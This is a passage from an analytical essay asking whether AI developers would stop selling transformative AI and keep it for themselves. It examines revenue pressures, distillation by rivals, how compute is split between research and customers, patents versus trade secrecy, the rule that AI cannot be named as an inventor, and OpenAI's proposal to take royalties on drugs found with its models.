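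The other objection is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea. He told an interviewer that he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and that concentrated power over AI was terrifying. But this is weak evidence of what he would do if keeping a model became much more profitable, because OpenAI's business is already to sell widely and he gave up nothing by saying this.

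In an essay published in May 2026, Abramovitch estimates that the leading AI companies can raise only about one more large round of investment before they have to become profitable. He doubts that they can cut costs enough, because they need ever more expensive models to keep up. He also doubts that they can raise prices enough, because open-source competitors can catch up in six to twelve months. He therefore expects them to keep some models for themselves and use them in businesses where having the only copy is especially valuable. His main example is trading.

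To show why a trader wouldn't sell a profitable strategy, Abramovitch imagines that the price of bitcoin differs by 1% between two exchanges. If only one trader knows this, that trader can make $1 million a year on $100 million of trades. If a second trader learns of it, competition might narrow the difference to 0.5%, leaving $500,000 in total, or $250,000 each if they share the trades equally. The first trader would lose $750,000 but could charge the second at most $250,000 for the information. Competition has reduced the total profit, which is called rent dissipation, so selling is a bad idea even for a seller who can collect everything the buyer gains.

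The argument is convincing for trading, but trading may be too small to replace sales. Abramovitch puts the industry's trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, and Anthropic would need about a third of that to match its third-quarter rate of sales. Abramovitch accepts that developers might keep selling their second-best models, or models without the abilities that trading needs. So his argument implies that developers will sell less of what they have, rather than stop selling.

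A commenter on the essay asked why shopping centre owners lease space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that the owners specialise in property and that most shops have low profit margins or small markets, so the owners would gain little by taking over. Trading is different because the profits can be very large.

The comparison with shopping centres depends on the tenant being able to do something the landlord can't. A clothes shop knows which clothes will sell, and a hospital that uses AI has doctors, patients and a licence. But a company that does little more than pass its customers' requests to a model may have nothing that the developer couldn't easily reproduce. A developer is therefore more likely to compete with that company than with the hospital.

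Specialisation is also a reason to keep selling. Staff and computers that a developer uses for trading can't also work on its next model. The commenter pointed out that a year's head start hasn't given the labs an unbeatable lead even in AI development, their speciality. It is unclear why a similar head start would give them one in an industry they know less well.

### Moving from models to products

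Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers can keep selling AI but will have to make their profits from something other than the model. When several companies sell nearly identical products and can change their prices freely, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. They think AI models come unusually close to meeting its conditions, because customers can compare models on hundreds of tests and the leading companies have similar costs.

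By one estimate, the industry will have invested $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. If it kept 5% of its revenue as profit and had five years to earn that money back, it would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six older industries that needed heavy investment. Railways, electricity companies, telephone networks and airlines mostly ended up with thin profits, while the companies that used their services captured most of the value. But business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI developers to sell finished products, help businesses reorganise their work and eventually supply "digital workers" that serve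 whole teams. Businesses can easily switch models, but would find it much harder to replace a system that holds their documents and runs their daily routines.

AI companies have begun to move towards selling their own applications alongside model access. Narayanan and Kapur note that ChatGPT has long brought in more of OpenAI's revenue than the company's API. Among Anthropic customers that spent at least $100,000 in a year, more than half used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. These customers were adding applications while continuing to buy model access.

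Current profit margins are a reason to doubt the prediction about prices. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Narayanan and Kapur expect such margins to shrink once the supply of computing power catches up with demand. AI companies may not be able to restore them by selling products, since Microsoft and Google already sell office software to many of the same businesses and can add AI to it at little visible cost.

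Narayanan and Kapur expect AI eventually to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but doubt that its developers will automatically keep even a small percentage of the value it creates. If they are right, several companies could own transformative AI and all sell it cheaply. They consider it highly implausible that one company will use self-improving AI to get far ahead of the others. The argument that nobody would sell transformative AI depends on something close to that scenario.

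A developer's move into products is weak evidence about how good its model is. A company might make products because its model is exceptional, or because its model is too ordinary for the company to profit from selling access.

### Distillation by rivals

Selling access also exposes a model to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the first model's answers. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI hides the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors can't train on that too.

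A rival may pay a developer far less for access than the developer loses by selling it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's lead is worth $500 million a month in extra profit, and that a rival pays $20 million for enough answers to catch up one month sooner. The developer loses $480 million by accepting that customer. It would refuse if it could recognise the rival, but a rival can buy through ordinary-looking accounts. The developer might then have to restrict honest customers too, by limiting their usage or by offering the newest model only inside its own products.

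Distillation also brings in revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* lists how much distillation contributes to Anthropic's sales as an unanswered question for investors. Anthropic has been trying to limit it but gave no further detail in its amended filing about how much revenue it affects, so it is hard to know what a stricter policy would cost.

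In June 2026, Lambert predicted that the leading companies' API businesses would decline. He expects developers to delay releasing their best models through APIs, partly to prevent distillation and partly to save computing power for more profitable uses. He thinks the change will be clear within five to ten years. His prediction requires only that models be expensive to develop and cheap to imitate, and they already are.

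A company worried about distillation would try to hide its model's reasoning and refuse suspicious buyers, but unlike a company that wants to use its AI alone, it would still sell finished products to everyone else. Refusing a known competitor is harder to interpret. After SpaceX, which also develops AI models, bought Cursor, OpenAI set 12 November 2026 as the date to end Cursor's API access. Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, so it had reasons to refuse Cursor whether or not it was worried about distillation.

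### When computing earns more in research

A developer can't use the same computers to serve customers and develop its next model at the same time. If research became more valuable, the developer could reduce sales even while each sale remained profitable.

Anthropic reported its total computing costs and its cost of serving customers in its stock-market filing, and Tom's Hardware estimated how the company split the rest.

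| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn (at most 44%) | $2.38bn (at most 27%) |
| Free access for users | At most $0.12bn | At most $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20bn (51%) | At least $5.93bn (66%) |

Anthropic spent more than twice as much on serving customers as a year earlier, and its revenue grew fourteenfold. So although the share of spending that went to serving customers fell, this doesn't show that the company has begun to keep its AI for itself. The research total includes work on models that Anthropic plans to sell, and the figures don't separate that work from Anthropic's own use of Claude, so we can't tell from them how much the company relies on its AI internally.

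OpenAI gives more of its computing to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly equally between customers and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI's share for customers therefore rose shortly before Anthropic's fell. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of figures cover different periods and use different methods.

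Anthropic has also said that its customers want more computing than it can supply. On average, each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in almost $7 of revenue. It could probably have increased its immediate income by moving some computers from research to serving customers, so its managers seem to have valued the research more. But an additional dollar spent on serving customers might have earned less than the average.

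Competition is enough to explain why a developer would put most of its computing into research. With rivals a few months behind, a developer that neglected its next model could soon lose most of its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's central business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company could believe this and act on it long before it had a transformative system.

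A company that is short of computing power can also rent more. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than its long-term deals, and gave this as a main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter. It seems to have preferred a temporary loss to sharp cuts in research or sales. Renting may become harder as developers need a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of that supply at the end of 2025.

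Ending sales would not free all the computers that serve customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developers may not control the computers running these services and so may be unable to use them for research.

The balance could still change quickly if AI models began doing much more of the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay for it, had recently been doubling about every month. If such use started at 1% of a company's computing power and the total stayed the same, monthly doubling would take it past half in under six months. It would take longer if the company were adding computers, and the doubling may stop well before then.

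A company that is only short of computing power would probably first raise prices or limit use, and keep serving the customers who pay the most. But one that had entered an industry itself might refuse even its highest-paying customers if they competed with it.

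## Would a developer patent what its AI invents?

A developer that used its AI to enter other industries would soon have inventions to protect, such as new drugs, batteries or chips. Companies patent only some of what they invent, and they have legal reasons to say little about an AI's part in an invention. Public patent records may therefore be an incomplete sign of what the AI has invented, although people who argue that nobody would sell transformative AI often expect its inventions to appear there.

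### What a patent gives and what it costs

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights until about 20 years after the application. In return, the owner has to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. Patent offices usually publish an application after 18 months, whether or not they later grant the patent. An applicant can keep the invention secret by withdrawing the application before it is published. One who applies only in the United States can also ask the patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent.

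To be patentable, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to specialists. It can be a molecule, a device or a process, but not a mathematical theorem or a law of nature. An AI that proved important theorems or discovered new physics would therefore produce no patents until someone found a practical use for the results. That use can qualify even if it relies on mathematics. In 1981, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that a method of curing rubber was eligible for a patent, although it used a well-known equation to time the process.

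The developer could instead keep a trade secret, which doesn't have to be inventive. According to *Secrecy and Patents*, the law requires only that the secret have commercial value, not be generally known and be guarded by its owner. But rivals may work out the secret by taking a product apart, whereas a patent binds even people who later make the same invention on their own.

### When secrecy pays more

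Companies do not always seek patents for their patentable inventions, though some writers have treated patenting as the obvious choice. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) quotes a 1991 article which claimed that "no rational person with a patentable invention would fail to seek a patent".

In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh sent a questionnaire to the managers of 3,240 research laboratories in American manufacturing and received 1,478 replies (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). For each method of protecting an innovation, they asked what percentage of the laboratory's innovations it had effectively protected over the previous three years. The answers could add up to more than 100%, because companies often protect one innovation in several ways.

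| Method of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Being first (lead time) | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Manufacturing capability | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Other legal means | 20.7% | 15.4% |

Secrecy worked better than patents for products, and more than twice as often for processes. A process is easier to hide because it stays inside the factory, which also makes it hard for a patent owner to tell when a rival is using it. Patents did best in drugs and medical equipment, where managers thought patents had protected more than half of new products. Even so, drug companies found secrecy slightly more effective than patents for products and almost twice as effective for processes.

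Cohen and colleagues also asked managers why they had decided against patenting their most recent unpatented invention. Almost a quarter said the main reason was how much an application would disclose. "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" asked an executive at a chemical company.

The survey measured the share of innovations that each method protected, not their value. A company might patent a tenth of its innovations and make most of its money from those. The results are also more than thirty years old and cover only manufacturing. But the reasons for secrecy apply well to an AI model that runs in its developer's data centre, because customers see its answers and not how the developer trained it. They apply badly to a drug, which a chemist can buy and analyse.

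### Little patents and big secrets

Economists have modelled the choice between patenting and secrecy mathematically. *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms* (Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski, 1985) describes a model in which the inventor knows how much a competitor could earn by imitating an invention, and the competitor doesn't. A patent may not stop every profitable imitation, but the competitor can learn something from the decision to patent. The inventor does best by patenting only some of its innovations. The competitor then stays out of the market when it sees a patent, and imitates when it doesn't. Companies that spend more on research patent a larger share of their innovations. The model doesn't predict that the unpatented innovations are the most important.

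Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, do predict this, at least where patents are weak. In their model, a company finds a cheaper way to make a product and decides whether to patent it and how much to reveal. Its only rival then either keeps the old method or copies what the patent reveals and risks paying damages. Both then choose how much to produce. The inventor wants the rival to know its costs have fallen, because the rival will expect tougher competition and produce less. But the inventor can prove this only by revealing knowledge the rival might copy.

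A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the size of the invention matters. Two companies make the same product at a cost of $60 a unit. If they produce *Q* million units a year between them, the price is 100 − *Q* dollars. One company invents a cheaper method. If it patents the method, it reveals the method in full, and its rival can expect to pay 20% of its own revenue in damages if it copies the method. If the inventor keeps the method secret, the rival assumes nothing has changed.

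Suppose the new method lowers the cost to $55. The rival doesn't copy it, because copying would save $5 a unit but cost a fifth of its revenue. But the rival learns that its competitor has become stronger and cuts production from 13.3 million units to 11.7 million, so the inventor earns more by patenting.

If the new method lowers the cost to $20, the rival copies it and risks the damages. The inventor can expect $250 million in damages but loses more than that to the extra competition, so it earns more by keeping the method secret. If the expected damages were 80% of revenue, the rival wouldn't copy even this invention, and the inventor would earn more with a patent.

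| New cost per unit | Expected damages, as a share of the rival's revenue | Inventor's profit with a patent | Inventor's profit with secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | 20% | $278m | $251m |
| $20 | 20% | $1,000m | $1,111m |
| $20 | 80% | $1,600m | $1,111m |

In Anton and Yao's full model, the inventor can also reveal part of a method, and the rival draws conclusions from how much the inventor reveals. Inventors patent and fully disclose small advances, which nobody copies. They patent medium-sized advances but hide part of the knowledge, and the rival copies the rest and pays damages, in effect an unofficial licence. They protect very large advances mainly by secrecy if patents are weak enough.

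If this is right, patents are a poor guide to an AI's biggest discoveries in fields where copying is hard to prove. A developer that found a much cheaper way to train models or make chips might publish nothing about it. Patents should be a better guide in fields such as drugs, where patent protection is strong and products are hard to keep secret.

In the model, the rival never discovers the method independently. This is doubtful when several developers have similar AI systems. If one company's AI can discover a new battery material, a rival's AI may discover it a few months later, and the rival could patent it first. Closely matched developers therefore have a reason to file quickly. A company with an unmatched system has less to fear from independent discovery, so it can keep more secrets. Among the companies that might have transformative AI, the one furthest ahead could therefore have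 the fewest patents.

### Why an AI can't be an inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to patent a food container and an emergency light that he said his AI system, DABUS, had invented by itself. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents for himself as the system's owner. Courts in several countries have had to decide whether the law allows this.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent cases, rejected Thaler's argument. The Patent Act describes inventors as "individuals". According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022), the court ruled as it did mainly because that word ordinarily means human beings and nothing in the Act suggests that Congress intended otherwise.

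The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). It held unanimously that an inventor must be a human being, not a company or a machine. It also rejected Thaler's claim that owning DABUS gave him a right to its inventions. He had relied on a rule that the owner of physical property can also own what it produces, but the court held that an invention isn't that kind of property. The judges stressed that they were interpreting existing law, not deciding whether it should allow patents on what machines invent.

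Thaler could probably have got his British patents if he had described his own role differently. Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown* reports that Lord Kitchin, one of the judges, repeatedly asked Thaler's lawyers why he hadn't named himself as the inventor. Ryan Abbott, who represented him, answered that this would have been dishonest because Thaler had not devised the inventions. RPC's *UK Supreme Court rejects AI as “inventor” under the Patents Act* (2024) notes that the court acknowledged in its judgment that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a tool.

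The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced its earlier rules in November 2025, compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. An AI may generate ideas, but the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. That person must have formed "a specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem, so a broad aim or a plan for further research isn't enough. Examiners must reject claims in any application that lists an AI as an inventor, but they normally presume that the people an application names are the true inventors.

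Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift, and in March 2026 they still described it as current. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the old and new versions interpret the same court decisions, so the law hasn't changed. They think that in practice the USPTO now wants its examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. That should make it easier to patent an invention in which AI played a large part, as long as a person is named as the inventor.

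This weakens an owner's claim to a patent the more independently its AI invents. If a manager asks an AI for a better battery and it designs one completely, the manager started with only a goal. It is unclear whether reading and understanding the finished design would count as conceiving it. If it doesn't, nobody can validly patent the battery. The developer would then have to keep the design secret, give it away, or have people do enough of the work to qualify as inventors.

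### The incentive to say little about AI

A patent is more secure if its owner can show that people conceived the invention, because a competitor can challenge the inventorship in court. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution, organise their research so that the inventors are clearly identifiable, and avoid naming AI systems in their applications. RPC similarly advises British businesses to emphasise any human input so that they can still name a person as the inventor.

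Following this advice isn't necessarily dishonest, because people still contribute to most inventions that involve AI. But it makes the public record much less useful. A search of the listed inventors would find almost no AI systems, and searching the full text wouldn't help much either, because an application has to explain how an invention works, not how anyone came up with it.

Insilico Medicine, which develops drugs with its own AI software, is a good example. Its best-known drug candidate, rentosertib, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says its software identified the protein the drug acts on and generated the molecule's design, which its chemists then refined and tested. In 2025 the company and its collaborators published the results of a 71-patient trial.

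An American patent on rentosertib must still name human inventors. A chemist who chose a structure from the software's suggestions, changed it after testing and settled on the final version could reasonably claim to have conceived the molecule. The patent would describe the molecule, how to make it and what it treats, so it would look much like a patent from a company that designs drugs without AI.

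Outsiders know about the software's role because Insilico has publicised it. Insilico wants investors and larger drug companies to value its technology, so it benefits from giving AI the credit. A developer that wanted to hide a powerful system could patent the same molecule without mentioning the AI. Any count of AI-made inventions based on company announcements will therefore overrepresent companies that sell AI relative to those that keep quiet about using it. The announcements may also exaggerate how much the AI did.

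A single success such as rentosertib is also weak evidence of general capability. Insilico built its software to discover drugs, and a company can be very good at that without having a system that could design an engine or run a business.

### What the AI developers have patented

The leading AI developers have few patents. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports figures from the patent data company IFI Claims for US patent applications in 2025. Samsung filed 682 applications for AI patents, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. OpenAI filed 27 applications and Anthropic seven, while DeepSeek and xAI filed none related to AI. Google's total doesn't show how many came from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

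These figures may be too low, because most applications that companies first filed after January 2025 would still have been secret when Axios published the figures in July 2026. But the gap between OpenAI and Google is probably too large to be explained by the delay in publishing applications.

OpenAI's total is also small. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* counts 140 patents and applications worldwide, of which 46 have been granted. PatentVest, a patent research firm, credits Anthropic with about 17 patent families. A family is all the applications filed in different countries for the same invention. Anthropic originally filed only about one of these families, so it must have acquired almost all the rest. PatentVest's count is hard to reconcile with the seven applications that Axios reports for 2025 alone. PatentVest and Axios may treat acquired or recently published applications differently.

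According to PatentVest's *OpenAI and Anthropic's IP portfolios*, OpenAI's patents mostly cover products such as ChatGPT, the video app Sora, AI agents and memory features, not the underlying model. Some came with OpenAI's acquisitions of Rain and Rockset. PatentVest says OpenAI hasn't patented the science behind its models because it keeps some of it secret and published some of it years ago, which prevents anyone from patenting that part now.

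A company with few patents may still care about them. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (The IPKat, 2024) found that OpenAI was asking for highly accelerated approval. Speed can matter because nobody can enforce a patent until an office grants it, which can take three to five years. OpenAI has since pledged to use its patents only defensively, but it would need granted patents for that too, because a company facing a patent lawsuit can threaten to sue back with its own.

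Nearly all these figures count patents on AI methods, such as a way of generating text or managing an agent's memory, and reveal little about what AI has invented. Rentosertib is a chemical, so a patent on it might not be counted as an AI patent, while a patent on a chatbot training method that an engineer invented without AI would be. Patents on AI methods can also cover things AI helped to invent, because developers now use AI to write much of their software and may patent some of the results. But an outsider can't tell from the subject of a patent whether an AI helped to invent it.

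Counts of patents on AI methods are a poor guide even to who has the best AI. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists China Southern Power Grid, an electricity company, with 622 patent families in generative AI and Nvidia with 497. OpenAI's portfolio remains modest, but nobody would conclude that the electricity company has better language models. Court rulings on what can be patented also affect how many AI patents companies apply for, regardless of what their systems can do. In July 2025, for example, the UK Supreme Court heard a case about whether a neural network is a computer program and whether the rules on computer programs exclude it from patents (NIPC Law, *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court*, 2026).

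The low patent numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence either way. Companies that rely on secrecy and whose AI hasn't yet invented much outside software would have few patents, but so would a company trying to hide a much more powerful system.

### False alarms

If a developer suddenly filed thousands of patents, that wouldn't prove its AI had started inventing. Companies file for many reasons besides protecting a valuable invention. In Cohen and colleagues' survey, 82% of those who had patented a product wanted to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, 59% wanted to prevent lawsuits and 47% wanted something to bargain with. DuPont patented over 200 substitutes for nylon in the 1940s to protect the original. Counting these as separate inventions would greatly overestimate how inventive DuPont had become.

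Patenting has also surged across the economy without AI doing the inventing. Gallini (2002), in *The Economics of Patents*, notes that American inventors filed around 60,000 applications a year through most of the 1980s and nearly 150,000 by the late 1990s. Filings rose in every major industrial sector. Cohen and colleagues suspected that court reforms and some very profitable lawsuits had made patents more useful as legal weapons, and that companies therefore felt they had to build larger collections than their rivals.

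AI could cause another surge by making applications cheaper to write. Suppose an application costs $10,000 to draft and $2,000 in fees. If an AI cut the drafting cost to $1,000, a company could file four applications for the price of one without inventing anything new. It could also divide one invention into many small claims, or patent every variation the AI could list.

Neowin's *Here's what latest data says about Apple and Google patents* reports that American patent applications fell by 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019. This is some evidence that AI wasn't yet producing large numbers of patentable inventions, but a fall in ordinary filings could have hidden an increase in filings for inventions made by AI.

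### Misses

Patents can also fail to reveal an AI that is inventing things. Its owner may keep the inventions secret, or may patent them through companies that nobody connects with the owner, as the Omegas do in Tegmark's story. Many of the inventions may also belong to the owner's customers. If a drug company pays for access to a model and uses it to find a new molecule, the drug company will normally apply for the patent. A developer that sells the public access to a highly inventive AI might therefore have few patents while its customers have thousands.

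Patent applications also become public only after a delay. If a developer finished such a system in January 2027 and filed its first applications that June, the public would normally see them around December 2028. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At that rate, anyone could have downloaded a model as good as the developer's long before its first applications were published. Patents are therefore more useful for working out afterwards what an AI did than for early warning.

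### A pattern that would be informative

The most telling pattern would be a run of valuable patents in unrelated fields from a company with few specialists in any of them. For example, a software company with no chemistry or engineering departments might patent a widely used battery material, an effective drug and a better turbine within two years. Each part of this pattern rules out a more ordinary explanation.

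The patents have to be valuable because a company can file worthless ones cheaply. They have to come from unrelated fields because an AI like Insilico's could account for many inventions in a single field. And the company has to have few specialists because Samsung and Google already patent in many fields by employing specialists in each. One would also have to check that the company hadn't bought the patents or the businesses behind them, since most of Anthropic's patents came from elsewhere.

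The rule that inventors must be human could make such a company easier to spot. It would have to name a person on each patent, and with few specialists on its staff, it might name the same few people repeatedly. A chemist can normally have dozens of patents on catalysts, but it would be very strange for one person to have valuable patents on catalysts, heart drugs and jet engines, all from the same year. The company could avoid this by hiring specialists in each field or spreading the patents among its subsidiaries, but both would take some effort.

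Value is the hardest part to judge quickly. Applying in many countries is expensive, so a company that does it probably thinks the invention is worth something. Better evidence comes later, if other companies pay for licences, the patent survives a court challenge or the owner keeps paying to renew it. For a drug, the best evidence is a successful trial, which can take years.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20% of companies with transformative AI would show this pattern, since most would use secrecy or sell access instead, and 1% of companies without it would. The likelihood ratio is 20, so seeing the pattern would raise a 10% chance that a company had transformative AI to about 69%. Not seeing it would lower the chance only to about 8%. The 69% may be too high, since an AI can be an excellent inventor without being transformative.

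## Are AI companies starting to claim a share of what their systems discover?

A developer that sells access to an inventive AI normally lets its customers keep the inventions and any patents on them. It could instead ask for a share of the proceeds, which would let it profit from discoveries without running its own laboratories, factories or clinical trials. OpenAI executives suggested this in early 2026, mainly for drugs. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, already has such contracts, and Anthropic has begun to develop a few drugs itself.

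A developer that asks for a share of its AI's discoveries may have come to value them more than the fees it charges. Drug companies have paid royalties to outside inventors for decades, so a royalty contract isn't unusual in itself. Its terms matter more, especially whether the developer gives anything up to get its share.

### OpenAI's proposal

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (2025), summarised Sam Altman's 2019 plan for earning money from a superintelligent AI as "We will create God and then ask it for money". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's income should grow with the value its AI delivers. OpenAI already earned money from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising. As AI moved into drug discovery, energy and financial modelling, she expected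 "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" to bring in a share of the value created.

Friar didn't define these terms, but they usually mean different things. A licence would give OpenAI the right to use a discovery, or to charge others for using it. An agreement based on intellectual property (IP) could make OpenAI part-owner of a patent. With outcome-based pricing, the customer keeps all the rights but pays according to results, such as $1 million for each molecule that passes a safety test. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, according to The Information.

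Some reports took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of what ordinary users discovered. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied it. He said that Friar was referring to interest from large organisations, that OpenAI wasn't making such deals yet, and that it would negotiate any future deals with companies individually.

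Altman gave more detail at a Cisco conference on 3 February. According to UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties* (2026), he suggested that OpenAI could subsidise drug companies' use of its models in return for royalties. He said OpenAI wasn't doing this yet, but he thought scientific discovery with AI would need so much capital that OpenAI might sometimes act as an investor.

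### What a royalty would be worth

Taking a royalty shows much confidence in an AI only if the developer waives its usual fee. If OpenAI charged the fee and got a royalty as well, it would risk nothing, so any developer that could get such terms would accept them, whether or not its AI was good. If OpenAI waived the fee, it would risk money as an investor does, because it would lose the cost of the computing whenever a drug failed.

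In an invented example, a biotechnology company needs $20 million worth of access to a model to find a drug. The developer can charge $20 million now or accept 2% of the drug's sales. If the drug succeeds, it will reach the market in ten years and sell for $1 billion a year for the next ten, so the royalty will total $200 million. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) puts the failure rate of drug candidates in clinical trials at 90%. With a 10% chance of success, the royalty is worth $20 million on average, the same as the fee.

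But the developer would have to wait more than a decade for the money. If it could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the royalty would be worth only about $4.7 million today, and the developer would need a royalty rate of more than 8% to match the fee. The required rate would probably be even higher, because many molecules fail before reaching a clinical trial.

If the developer instead believes its AI doubles the drug's chance of success to 20%, a royalty of just over 4% would be enough. A developer that trusts its AI can therefore accept terms that would look like a bad deal to others.

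A developer would also have to choose its drugs well. A biotechnology company that was sure of its drug would rather pay the fee and keep all the sales, while one with doubts would prefer to offer a royalty. A developer that couldn't tell good candidates from bad ones might therefore end up with a share in mostly bad ones. If a developer waived its fees for many drugs, that would be fairly good evidence that it believed its AI could predict which drugs work, but much weaker evidence that the AI was good at anything else.

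OpenAI also has a practical reason to prefer fees to royalties. Friar calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI and says that OpenAI's revenue has grown in step with its supply of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing power and more than $20 billion in annualised revenue, or over $10 billion per gigawatt. At that average, giving drug companies a tenth of a gigawatt for a year would cost OpenAI about $1 billion in revenue, and the first royalties might not arrive until the late 2030s.

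### Clinical trials as a bottleneck

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, predicted in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work* (2026) that drug companies would refuse to pay OpenAI royalties. He compares the proposal to giving the novelist Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for royalties on his next book. AI can already suggest plenty of candidate molecules, and these generally do better than conventional ones in phase 1 trials, which test safety. But Albergotti says they are no more likely to win approval. Trials also keep getting more expensive, and he thinks AI could make them only slightly cheaper.

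The comparison works if the AI contributes little or is easy to replace. At the moment it is easy to replace, because a drug company that dislikes OpenAI's terms can pay a competitor's ordinary fee for a similar model. OpenAI could insist on a royalty only if its model found drugs that other models couldn't.

However, expensive trials can make a good candidate more valuable. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, thinks AI could raise the success rate of new drugs from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. That would cut the average number of candidates a company has to test for each success from 12.5 to 6.25. If testing a candidate cost an average of $200 million (an invented figure), the improvement would save $1.25 billion for each approved drug. Comparing such an AI to Microsoft Word would understate its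 value, but Albergotti's point is that AI hasn't yet raised the share of drugs that win approval.

Narasimhan also thinks AI could cut the time from a finished drug candidate to approval from about twelve years to seven or eight. He attributes about 40% of the twelve years to slow information handling and operations, and the rest to biology, since animals and patients take time to respond to treatment. That 40% is just under five years, so his forecast requires AI to remove most of it. He made the forecast at an Anthropic event, and Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) lists him as a member of its board, so there is reason to treat the forecast with some caution. Even he says the hardest part is still working out whether a drug acts on the right biological target.

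Albergotti blames the inaccuracy of AI models in biology largely on sparse data, and OpenAI's charity partly agrees. Mahajan and Trefethen, writing for the OpenAI Foundation, expect many remaining medical breakthroughs to require more data as well as better models. The foundation is giving more than $125 million to create and preserve public datasets. One project will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and another will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private.

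Altman's argument about capital doesn't fully answer Albergotti. If trials are the main expense, drug companies need money for them, and free access to a model won't provide it. OpenAI could provide cash too, but then it would be doing what other drug investors do. Altman's argument is stronger for research where computing is the main expense, such as when an AI must work on one problem for months. A share of the results would then be a normal return on a large contribution. But research can need a lot of computing whether or not the AI is transformative.

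Drug trials take so long that a developer that built an excellent drug-designing AI in 2026 would probably have no approved drugs from it before the 2030s. A lack of drug income now is therefore very weak evidence about what a developer's AI can do.

### Novo Nordisk and Orchestra Bio

In April 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The companies planned to use AI first in research, manufacturing and commercial operations. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* reported that neither company replied when asked whether OpenAI would receive part of any drug sales. The partnership is as consistent with an ordinary fee as with a royalty, since much of the work isn't drug discovery. Novo Nordisk also has its own factories, trial teams and sales staff, so it had little need to give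 up a share of sales.

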